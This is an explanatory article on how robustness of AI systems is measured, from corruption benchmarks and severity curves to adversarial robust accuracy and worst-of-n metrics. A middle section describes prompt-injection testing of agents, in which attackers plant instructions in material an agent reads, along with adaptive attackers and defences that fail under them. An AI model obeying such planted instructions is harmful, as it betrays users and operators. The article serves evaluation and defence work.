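An agent that made ten calls per task would meet a lasting fault in 19% of tasks (1 − 0.979¹⁰). Even if it failed all of those tasks, it would keep about 81% of its accuracy, provided the faults fell evenly across easy and hard tasks. The format changes were also set to the middle of three available strengths. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they left out larger disruptions, such as a new version of a tool's interface. Their results show that paraphrases separated these models better than these faults did, but they don't show that wording is a greater danger to agents than broken tools are.

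The effect of paraphrasing also depended on the benchmark. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but several lost a lot on the general-assistant tasks of GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little harm to an airline agent because it has only a few valid actions to choose from. An agent searching the web, however, can start with the wrong search and never correct course.

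The paraphrases may account for part of the variation. In one published example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A rewritten version mentions France and names Paris directly, which saves the agent a step, and specifies "recent" data instead of the most recent. Such a paraphrase changes the task as well as the wording, and could raise or lower the score.

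Capping the ratio at 1 hides cases where a perturbation makes tasks easier. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in the original wording and 66 after paraphrasing, its ratio is 1.10 but is reported as 1. Its developers would want to know about the improvement, because it may mean the original wording was unclear.

The cap also distorts averages. Suppose paraphrasing has no real effect on a group of agents, and chance alone gives half of them a ratio of 0.9 and the other half 1.1. The average is 1 without the cap and 0.95 with it, so the cap makes the group look slightly fragile. Chance can easily produce differences this large on small benchmarks. If an agent solves 13 of the 26 τ-bench tasks in one pass and 12 in the next, its ratio is 0.92.

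Averaging the three ratios can hide a weakness in one of them. The leading agent on the Princeton tracker has a robustness score of 0.94. If its ratios for faults and formats were both 1, its ratio for paraphrases would be 0.82. A buyer whose customers write in a hurry should check the paraphrase ratio separately, along with the uncapped accuracies used to calculate it.

### The severity at which a model stops being useful

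Every score so far combines mild and severe conditions or tests only one level of severity. A severity curve plots performance at each level, which shows whether it declines gradually or collapses. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) uses these curves to test virtual sensors, models that estimate something hard to measure from other readings. One example estimates a person's heart rate from the sensors in a wristband.

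Their benchmark, MuViS-C, damages one sensor at a time in ten ways, such as a constant offset, a slow drift or a reading that freezes. Each failure has 20 levels of severity from 0.05 to 1. The measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large ones. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average RMSE over every combination of failure, sensor and severity, and the relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides that by the clean error:

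$$\text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any combination makes the model no better than a naive predictor, one that always gives the average value from the training data:

$$s_{\text{cross}}=\min\{\,s:\ \text{RMSE}_{d,c,s}\ge\text{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}\ \text{for some failure } d \text{ and sensor } c\,\}$$

In the following example, a heart-rate monitor has an error of 4 beats per minute on clean data, and the naive predictor has an error of 12. The test applies an offset to each of two sensors at four severities.

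| Damaged sensor | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 5 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| Temperature | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mPC is 56/8 = 7 beats per minute, the rPC is 7/4 = 1.75, and the crossing severity is 0.75. Excluding the temperature sensor, which this model evidently ignores, would raise the rPC to 10/4 = 2.5 but leave the crossing severity at 0.75. Including harmless combinations can therefore make the average look better.

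Brandt and colleagues tested six types of model on nine datasets, from air quality to racing cars, and found that every model became worse than the naive predictor under at least one setting. In one case, an offset in one of six sensors caused large errors in a heart-rate estimate. Gradient-boosted trees, which are older and simpler than the neural networks tested, were among the most robust models, though rankings varied considerably between datasets.

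The meaning of a crossing severity depends on the type of failure. In MuViS-C, an offset of severity 1 moves a reading by three standard deviations, so 0.05 is a small error of 0.15 standard deviations. For a frozen sensor, the severity only determines the value at which it freezes, so even at 0.05 the sensor has failed completely and is stuck near its average reading. A crossing severity of 0.05 could therefore mean that a model can't tolerate a slight offset, which would be alarming, or that it can't do without one of its sensors, which may be unavoidable. Publishing the type of failure and the sensor alongside the number would show which is the case.

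The number of sensors also matters, because any combination of sensor and failure could produce an early crossing. A chemical-plant dataset in the benchmark has 33 inputs and so 330 such combinations. Brandt and colleagues rank the models within each dataset rather than compare raw values across datasets.

The naive predictor is also a low standard. A heart-rate monitor with an error of 11 beats per minute still outperforms it in the example, but few doctors would rely on that monitor. A buyer can instead set the threshold at the largest error they can tolerate. If that is 6 beats per minute, the crossing severity in the example drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

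### Who chooses the perturbations and their weights

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as an average that should approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. The mCE, however, gives every corruption the same weight. Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the score whether the camera is in a bright studio or a dark car park. Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that they set the strongest faults in their benchmark for comparability and ease of testing rather than from records of how often such faults occur. They also test all severities equally often, although mild faults may be far more common in a given factory.

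Weighting the conditions differently can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model X loses 2 points of accuracy in rain and 20 in snow, and model Y loses 8 in each. With equal weights, the average loss is 11 points for X and 8 for Y. In a city where it rains 20% of the time and snows 5% of the time, X loses 0.2 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.4 points on average over the year, and Y loses 0.25 × 8 = 2. X performs better there on average, though the city may still want to keep it off the road in snow.

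Artificial perturbations are popular because anyone can apply them to any image in exact amounts. But Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes at best weakly predicted robustness to the natural changes they tested. Windmann and colleagues accordingly describe their benchmark as a way to screen models, and advise operators to retest with the faults recorded in their own system.

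### When models train on the perturbations

A developer who knows which perturbations a benchmark contains can train a model on them. ResNet-50's corruption errors for the three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C are 80%, 82% and 83%. If training on noisy photos halved these errors, the mCE would fall from 76.7% to 68.5%, almost level with ResNeXt-50's, even if the model were no better at the other 12 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur wasn't enough to handle other kinds. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, or at least to disclose when they do, and supply four extra corruptions to use during development.

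Other benchmarks are designed to test models under unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues describe a later variant of ImageNet-C with ten corruptions, which its designers chose to look as different as possible from the original ones. Windmann and colleagues provide seven types of fault for training and score models on eight different types. Only one of the methods they compared trained on the seven. It reduced degradation the most on a road-traffic dataset, where missing and frozen readings caused most of the degradation, but other methods did better where distorted values were the main problem. Its training therefore helped more with some new faults than with others.

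The separation is less clear in MuViS-C. One of the three methods for improving robustness trains a model to reconstruct readings from simulated sensor failures, and the ten failures in the test come from the same earlier work as the method. The method's results may partly reflect training on failures similar to those in the test.

Training a system on perturbations makes sense if it will meet them in use. If the pressure gauges in a plant always drift upwards with age, the operator should train the model on upward drift, and the relevant test also uses upward drift. But that test can't show how the model would perform under a failure nobody had anticipated.

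Such training can also make a model less accurate under normal conditions, as all three methods in MuViS-C did when the sensors were working. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the perturbation occurs. For example, if training raises a model's accuracy on foggy photos from 80% to 86% but lowers it on clear ones from 95% to 94%, the model makes fewer errors overall only when more than one photo in seven is foggy.

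## How is resistance to deliberate attack measured?

Fog and failing sensors affect a system whether or not they hit its weak points. An attacker searches for the weak points, so a model can cope well with random damage and still fail when somebody sets out to fool it. Tests of image classifiers therefore often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model answers correctly under every change in a defined set. If S(x) is the set of allowed versions of image x, including the original, and y is the correct label, the robust accuracy of model f over N images is

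$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

The minimum is 1 if the model labels every allowed version correctly and 0 if it gets even one wrong. (More lenient measures require correct answers under most of the changes rather than all of them.)

One widely used set of allowed changes lets every colour value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most 8. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos in ten categories, has 3,072 colour values, so a single photo can have up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can test them all, so testers look for an upper and a lower bound.

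### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

An attack searches the allowed set for a version of the image that the model gets wrong. If the search finds one, the image isn't robust, but if it doesn't, a better search still might. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no altered version in the set changes the model's answer. Most proof methods can fail on an image that is in fact robust. Certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

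Suppose a tester runs two attacks and a proof method on the same 100 images:

| Test | Images still correct, or certified |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92 |
| Attack A alone | 62 |
| Attack B alone | 64 |
| Both attacks (the image must survive each) | 50 |
| Certificate | 38 |

Robust accuracy on these images is between 38% and 50%. Attack B is weaker than A on its own, but it breaks 12 images that A does not, so running both lowers the upper bound from 62% to 50%. Another 12 images may or may not be robust, because neither attack broke them and the proof method could not prove them robust. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof method could raise the lower one.

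Testing more images wouldn't close the gap. If the 100 images are a random sample, sampling error widens the range for similar images to roughly 29% to 60%. With 10,000 images, sampling error would add only about one point at each end, but the status of about 1,200 images would still be unknown.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with its own testing software, describes two ways to obtain certificates. For networks with under a million parameters (adjustable numbers), a program can analyse the network directly. Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. The model classifies many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most common answer is used. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, no sufficiently small change to the image can alter it. This guarantee is statistical, with a confidence of 99% or 99.9% in Talluri's software, and it covers the voting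 procedure rather than the network alone.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produces it, and He and colleagues found bugs in three established verification programs. Testers can combine a certificate with an attack result only if both cover the same set of changes, because a proof about one type of change gives no lower bound for another.

### How weak attacks made defences look strong

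Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and a badly tuned attack makes the defence look better than it is. Some defences also made errors harder for the usual attacks to find without making the errors rarer. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and used it to retest more than 50 defended models. Talluri recounts that robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. The public leaderboard RobustBench (2021) built on this work and runs a fixed suite of attacks on every model.

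Standard attacks make scores easier to compare, but the scores are still only upper bounds on robustness. A later attack by Guo and colleagues outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. An unchanged model's upper bound can only fall as attacks improve, so it helps to know when a leaderboard score was measured.

Defences that use randomness need repeated trials as well. Suppose a defence alters each image at random before the model classifies it, and the model then labels one attacked photo correctly 70% of the time. A single trial has a 70% chance of recording the photo as robust. The chance that ten trials all give the right label is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that tests of one family of random defences had used too few trials and faulty calculations, and that the apparent robustness fell sharply once they corrected both.

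### More than one type of change

The usual RobustBench limit of 8 applies to each colour value separately. A different limit could cap the total change across the image, which would allow large changes to a few values. A model trained to withstand attacks under one type of limit may be weak against attacks under another.

In April 2026, Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench against several types of change. Compared with the usual single-type test, measured robustness was 12.3 points lower on average across the types and 23.5 points lower for each model's worst type. The ten models average 63.6% on the leaderboard. If the drops are measured from those scores, robustness was about 51% for the average type and 40% for the worst. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but that gap is 11.2 points in the results section.

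These figures come from one researcher's test of ten models, run with the researcher's own software, so they need independent confirmation. They also depend on how large the allowed changes were. The test included limits up to about ten times the leaderboard's, and larger changes reduce accuracy more. The direction of the result is easier to believe, because Dai and colleagues (2023) had already tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

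Even the worst-type figure can overstate robustness, because it is the lowest of several separate scores, while an attacker can choose a different type of change for each image. In the 100-image example, the lower of the two scores was 62, but only 50 images survived both attacks.

### Attack success within k attempts

A language model accepts any text, so there is no natural equivalent of "each colour value may move by 8". Testers instead give an attacker a list of goals, such as getting an agent to reveal a customer's address, and a number of attempts at each. The attack success rate at k attempts is the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once in k attempts:

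$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{\text{goals achieved at least once in }k\text{ attempts}}{\text{all goals}}$$

If the judge is accurate, the best possible attacker would succeed at least this often with the same number of attempts.

The calculation used earlier for ten repeated refund requests extends to any number of attempts. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

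$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, show how far this can be from the truth. Gray Swan, a security company, tested it for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates in this table:

| Attempts per goal | Measured | Formula with p = 4.7% |
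|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

An article in VentureBeat labels the same three figures as coding results, but the coding table in Anthropic's system card for the model has different numbers. With extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts), the attack success rate in coding was 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. Without extended thinking, it was 0.7% and 17.5%. Taking 63% as the coding result would make the model seem far easier to attack in coding than Anthropic's test found.

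### Easy goals and hard goals

The formula assumes that all goals are equally difficult. Suppose instead that 37 goals in 100 are impossible and each attempt at the other 63 has a 7.5% chance of success. The success rate would then be 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred, almost exactly the measured results. Early attempts achieve the easier goals, and later attempts fail because only the impossible goals remain.

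Unequal difficulty always pulls in this direction. If p varies from goal to goal and attempts at the same goal are independent, then

$$\text{expected ASR@}k=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\ \le\ 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

The inequality holds because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. Similar attempts that tend to fail together have the same effect, since an attempt that nearly copies an earlier one adds little to the chance of success.

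The close match doesn't prove that 37% of the goals are impossible. If each attempt at those goals had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the overall success rate at 100 attempts would rise by less than half a percentage point, which few tests could detect. At 10,000 attempts, however, it would reach about 86%. A test with 100 attempts per goal can't distinguish impossible goals from very unlikely ones, so 63% may not be the ceiling.

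### Attackers that learn

An attacker who learns from failures makes the rate grow faster than the formula predicts. If attempt j succeeds with probability pⱼ, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

Suppose each of the first ten attempts has a 1% chance of success, and each of the next forty has a 5% chance because the attacker has learned what nearly works. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95⁴⁰, or 88%. If the chance stayed at 1% per attempt, it would be 39%.

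The coding test in Anthropic's card used an adaptive attacker, a program from Gray Swan that refines its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 0.3% success rate on one attempt would rise to 45% over 200 attempts, and a 0.7% rate would rise to 75%. The measured rates at 200 attempts were 10.0% and 17.5%, so differences in difficulty still seem to have outweighed the attacker's learning.

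Whether a defence looks effective can still depend on whether it is tested against a fixed or an adaptive attacker. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of twelve published defences that had done well on fixed tests failed against attackers who adapted to them. Relying on fixed tests is the same mistake that AutoAttack exposed in work on image classifiers. A defence that blocks a list of known attacks scores well on that list, even if a slightly different attack would succeed.

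### System-card figures from 2026

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it has stopped using the Gray Swan benchmark on which Opus 4.5 was first, because Claude models had come close to the maximum score. A newer benchmark replaces it, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic built it with Gray Swan, AISI, AISI's American counterpart and other developers. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate:

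| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Formula at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula's estimates are too high for all three models, even after allowing for rounding in the single-attempt rates. The gap between models also depends on the number of attempts. Sol's rate is about 15 times Opus 5's after one attempt and 10 times after 15 attempts. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among the models from other developers, at 16.5% after 15 attempts.

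Anthropic competes with the other developers in this comparison. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. This difference would, if anything, favour the other models. The attacks came from a public competition, and the benchmark's designers kept those that worked on several models, so the rates are for strong known attacks rather than typical ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it included.

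### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Anthropic's July card also gives two rates for each of several tests: the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and 10 in web browsing. The results below are for models that used extended thinking. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks what an agent's tools return before the agent acts on it.

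| Test and model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 with probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browsing, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

The browsing results show that successful attacks can be concentrated in a few scenarios. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Within those 11, attacks worked more than 40% of the time. If every attempt had carried the same 3.70% chance of success, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

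The two rates can also lead to different conclusions about how two models compare. In browsing, Opus 5 did four times as badly as Sonnet 5 by attempts but only slightly worse by scenarios, at 11 against 9. For Mythos 5 in coding, adding probes slightly reduced the number of successful attempts but spread them over more scenarios. With so few successes, chance could easily explain that change.

Attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, compared with a reported rate of 10.0% for Opus 4.5. This difference isn't evidence that robustness declined, because the two system cards describe different attack procedures. In the July test, the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before attacking the new ones.

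The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of people once each, with a government that tries thousands of variations on one target. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page that 100,000 agents read once each, a success rate of 0.2% per attempt gives an expected 200 successes. But the agents all read the same text, so the outcomes could be far from independent. An attacker who plants many such pages may get nothing from most of them and thousands of successes from one.

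The number of attempts matters more when an attacker concentrates on one target, but each attempt may be detected. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, partly because real attackers face this risk. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and each failure has a 2% chance of getting the attacker blocked. Without detection, 200 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. With detection, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is at most about 20% (0.005/(0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02)), however many attempts they plan.

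### What counts as an attempt and a success

The judge's errors matter more when the attacker has many attempts. Suppose an agent never follows a planted instruction, but the judge wrongly records a success in 0.5% of attempts. After 100 attempts per goal, the judge will have recorded at least one success for 39% of the goals (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). In the browser test for Opus 4.5, the judge was another Anthropic model. Anthropic says this judge misses almost no real successes but sometimes records false ones, so the published rates were probably too high. The July 2026 browser test uses a program to check whether the harmful action took place.

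In the earlier test, models took different routes through the websites and didn't all come across the planted text. Anthropic therefore divided the number of successful attacks on each model by the number that model encountered. Dividing by all planted attacks could make an agent look safe because it is bad at finding the right page. For the later test, Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

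Failure rates can also depend on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a low failure rate for attacks in the chat itself and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The higher rates are more relevant to a company that gives an agent access to its email, since an attack could arrive in a message.

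Many buyers have only a single score. A June 2026 comparison in VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates at several attempt counts, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave one score and Google and Meta published no series of rates by attempt count. The success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine the risk across a hundred attempts.

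## What measures lie between the average and the worst case?

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the model mislabels any allowed version of it, however rare. In an average, good results in common conditions can outweigh terrible ones in a rare condition. Several measures fall between these extremes, and the choice of measure can determine which of two systems looks better.

Suppose two AI systems each face ten equally likely conditions. System A makes errors on 10% of tasks in nine of them and on 60% in the tenth, such as heavy snow. System B makes errors on 20% of tasks in all ten.

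| Measure of error | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median condition | 10% | 20% | A |
| Mean of all ten conditions | 15% | 20% | A |
| Mean of the worst half | 20% | 20% | Tie |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 35% | 20% | B |
| Worst condition | 60% | 20% | B |

A's worst half is the snow and four ordinary conditions, so its mean is (60% + 4 × 10%)/5 = 20%. Its worst fifth is the snow and one ordinary condition, with a mean of 35%.

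### Quantiles

Let F(e) be the share of conditions in which the error rate is at most e. The quantile at level p is the lowest error rate that the system stays within in at least a fraction p of conditions:

$$Q(p)=\min\{\,e:\ F(e)\ge p\,\}$$

For A, Q(0.9) is 10% and Q(0.95) is 60%. A quantile does not measure how bad results are beyond its level, so Q(0.9) would still be 10% if A failed every task in snow.

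In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) measure a model's accuracy over all the questions with each of many prompt templates, the standard wordings that testers put around a question. They then take quantiles across the templates. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user without that skill.

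Running 100 templates on every question costs 100 times as much as running one. Their method, PromptEval, runs a small, balanced sample of template-question pairs and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, each template i has a quality θ, each question j has a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question with β = 0 and a 50% chance on one with β = 1. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, PromptEval accurately estimated the performance quantiles across 100 templates using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates on the full exam.

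These quantiles can miss failures on individual questions because each template's score is already an average over questions. Suppose a model fails every odd-numbered question under one template and every even-numbered question under another. It scores 50% under both, so every quantile is 50%, even though each question has a template under which the model fails.

### Conditional value at risk

CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction α, does take account of how bad the worst cases are. If L is the loss in a randomly chosen condition, then

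$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{a}\left\{a+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-a,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

For A with α = 0.2, the minimum is at a = 10%, which gives 10% + (0.1 × 50%)/0.2 = 35%, as in the table. (Some publications label the same quantity by the fraction left out, so "CVaR at 0.95" can mean the mean of the worst 5%.)

CVaR is also the highest mean error possible when the mix of conditions can change within a limit. With α = 0.5, no condition may become more than twice as common as in the test. Snow could then make up at most 20% of A's tasks, which would give a mean error of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. This interpretation is useful to an evaluator who thinks the test's mix of conditions is only roughly right.

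The result depends on whether α is a fraction of conditions or of tasks. If each system attempts 1,000 tasks, 100 in each condition, A fails 150 and B fails 200. The worst fifth of each system's tasks then contains 150 failures out of 200 for A, an error rate of 75%, and 200 out of 200 for B. A therefore does better than B on the worst fifth of tasks but worse on the worst fifth of conditions. A small α also leaves little data, since the worst 1% of 1,000 test episodes is only ten.

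### Worst-group accuracy

Testers often divide the test cases into groups, such as customers by language, and report the accuracy of the group with the lowest score:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct answers in group }g}{\text{cases in group }g}$$

A scores 40% and B scores 80% when each of the ten conditions is its own group. The measure shows poor performance only in groups that somebody thought to define. If the tester had combined snow and rain in equal parts into one group, A would score 65%.

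Small groups make the measure too pessimistic, because the lowest of several noisy results is low partly by chance. With 50 tasks per condition, B's lowest measured accuracy would be about 71% on average, even though its true accuracy is 80% in every condition. A system tested on many small groups can therefore look worse than one tested on a few large groups, even if both are equally accurate in every group.

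### The worst of n prompts

A model's answer can depend on how a user phrases a question. In an example from *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7b-chat was asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam. It correctly answered that the email was probably spam, but said the opposite when the instruction was paraphrased.

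They collected ten paraphrases of each query in a set of everyday requests. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked and corrected them. With the original, each query i has n = 11 wordings, and s is the score of the answer to wording j:

$$\text{worst-of-}n=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{1\le j\le n}s_{ij}$$

The score is a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo also as the judge, so 50% means that the model does equally well. The two strongest of the seven models had these results:

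| Model | Original wording | Mean of 11 | Worst of 11 | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |

Llama ranks first on the original and worst wordings, and Gemma ranks first on the best wording and on the mean. The 0.7-point gap on the worst wording is weak evidence of a real difference, especially as Cao and colleagues report no error bars. The models are old now, but the choice of measure would have the same effect for newer ones.

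Few users would experience the 9.4%, because it assumes that someone chooses the worst available wording for every query. It is also specific to n. With one wording picked at random, the expected score is the mean, 29.2%, and every added wording can only lower the minimum. In the ten-condition example, if a tester draws n conditions at random, with repeats allowed, the expected worst error of A is

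$$10\%+50\%\times(1-0.9^{n})$$

This gives 15% for one draw, 30% for five and 43% for ten. B stays at 20%, so A looks better with one or two draws and worse with three or more. Two worst-of-n scores are comparable only if n and the method of choosing the wordings are the same.

Testers can't avoid this search by reusing a list of bad prompts. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models, and even the three Llama models shared a worst wording for only 2% of queries. The model's internal states didn't reliably indicate which wording was worst either. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) also describes the worst paraphrase as hard to find, and reports that for Llama-2-13b-chat the best wording could receive twice the reward of the worst.

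### Success every time or at least once

Repeating a task k times gives two further measures. If p is the chance of success on a randomly chosen task and the attempts at that task are independent, then

$$\text{all-}k=\mathbb{E}\big[p^{k}\big]\qquad\qquad \text{any-}k=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^{k}\big]$$

All-k is the share of tasks on which the system succeeds in all k attempts, which matters when nobody checks its work. Any-k is the share on which it succeeds in at least one of the k attempts, which is useful if someone can recognise a good result and discard the others. Attack success within k attempts is an any-k measure from the attacker's point of view.

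Suppose systems A and B attempt each task four times under one condition, and every task in that condition has the same chance of success:

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 85% | 80% |
| All four succeed | 0.9 × 0.9⁴ + 0.1 × 0.4⁴ = 59% | 0.8⁴ = 41% |
| At least one succeeds | 1 − (0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.6⁴) = 98.7% | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% |

All-k favours A, even though B is steadier, because it averages over conditions and A is more likely than B to succeed four times in a row in nine of them. Snow hurts A more on any-k, because almost all the tasks that A fails four times are in snow.

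The gap between the all-k and any-k rates shows how much outcomes vary from one attempt to the next. If the same tasks failed every time, both rates would equal the single-attempt rate. If every task instead had the same 79% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rates over four attempts would be 39% and 99.8%. GPT-5's results on the retail tasks of τ-bench fall between these two cases, with an all-four rate of 58% and an any-four rate of 92%.

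With more than k runs per task, an evaluator can use every group of k. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate of all-k for that task is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose k runs:

$$\widehat{\text{all-}k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Four successes in five runs give an all-2 estimate of 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but that method overestimates on average. Both measures also change with k, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing k. As k grows, all-k falls towards the share of tasks that the system never fails.

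### One parameter from average to maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the average and the maximum with a single formula. For one input, let ℓ(δ) be the model's loss under perturbation δ, and let μ be a probability distribution over the perturbations. The score is

$$\|\ell\|_{\mu,q}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(\delta)^{q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

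At q = 1, the score is the mean loss. A higher q gives large losses more influence, and the score approaches the maximum loss as q goes to infinity. With the ten error rates as losses, A scores 15% at q = 1, 21% at q = 2, 48% at q = 10 and 59% at q = 100. B scores 20% at every q, so its score is lower than A's once q exceeds about 1.8.

One way to estimate the score for a real model is to draw random perturbations, raise each loss to the power q, average the results and take the qth root. When q is large, however, the score depends mostly on rare perturbations with high losses. If these make up one in 10,000, then 500 draws have a 95% chance of missing them all.

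Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling, which moves gradually towards high-loss perturbations. It draws each perturbation δ with a probability proportional to μ(δ)ℓ(δ)ᵗ, while t rises in equal steps from 0 to q. For A with q = 2, the chance of drawing snow is 10% at t = 0, 40% at t = 1 and 80% at t = 2. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way, and with enough draws it approaches the correct value, 21%. In an image model, the sampler takes small steps from one perturbation to the next and, where possible, uses the slope of the loss to find those with high losses.

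Rice and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The table gives the losses of three CIFAR-10 models when each colour value could move by about 8 on the scale of 255:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
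| Against attacks | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The model trained with noise has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and the model trained against attacks has the lowest from q = 100 onward. Poor estimates would hide this change. At q = 1,000, simple random sampling gave almost equal losses for the two models, 0.756 and 0.761, although it used as many steps as path sampling. Even the path-sampling estimates may be too low, because a sampler that misses harmful perturbations always underestimates the loss.

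However, q has no everyday meaning. A user can't translate a loss of 2.72 at q = 100 into a share of photos or a number of accidents, and has no obvious reason to prefer q = 100 to q = 50.

### Correct on all but a stated fraction

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, raise the same objection to q and propose a parameter that is easier to interpret. An image counts as robust if the model labels it correctly under all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations:

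$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,P_{\delta}\big(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big)\ge 1-\rho\,\Big]$$

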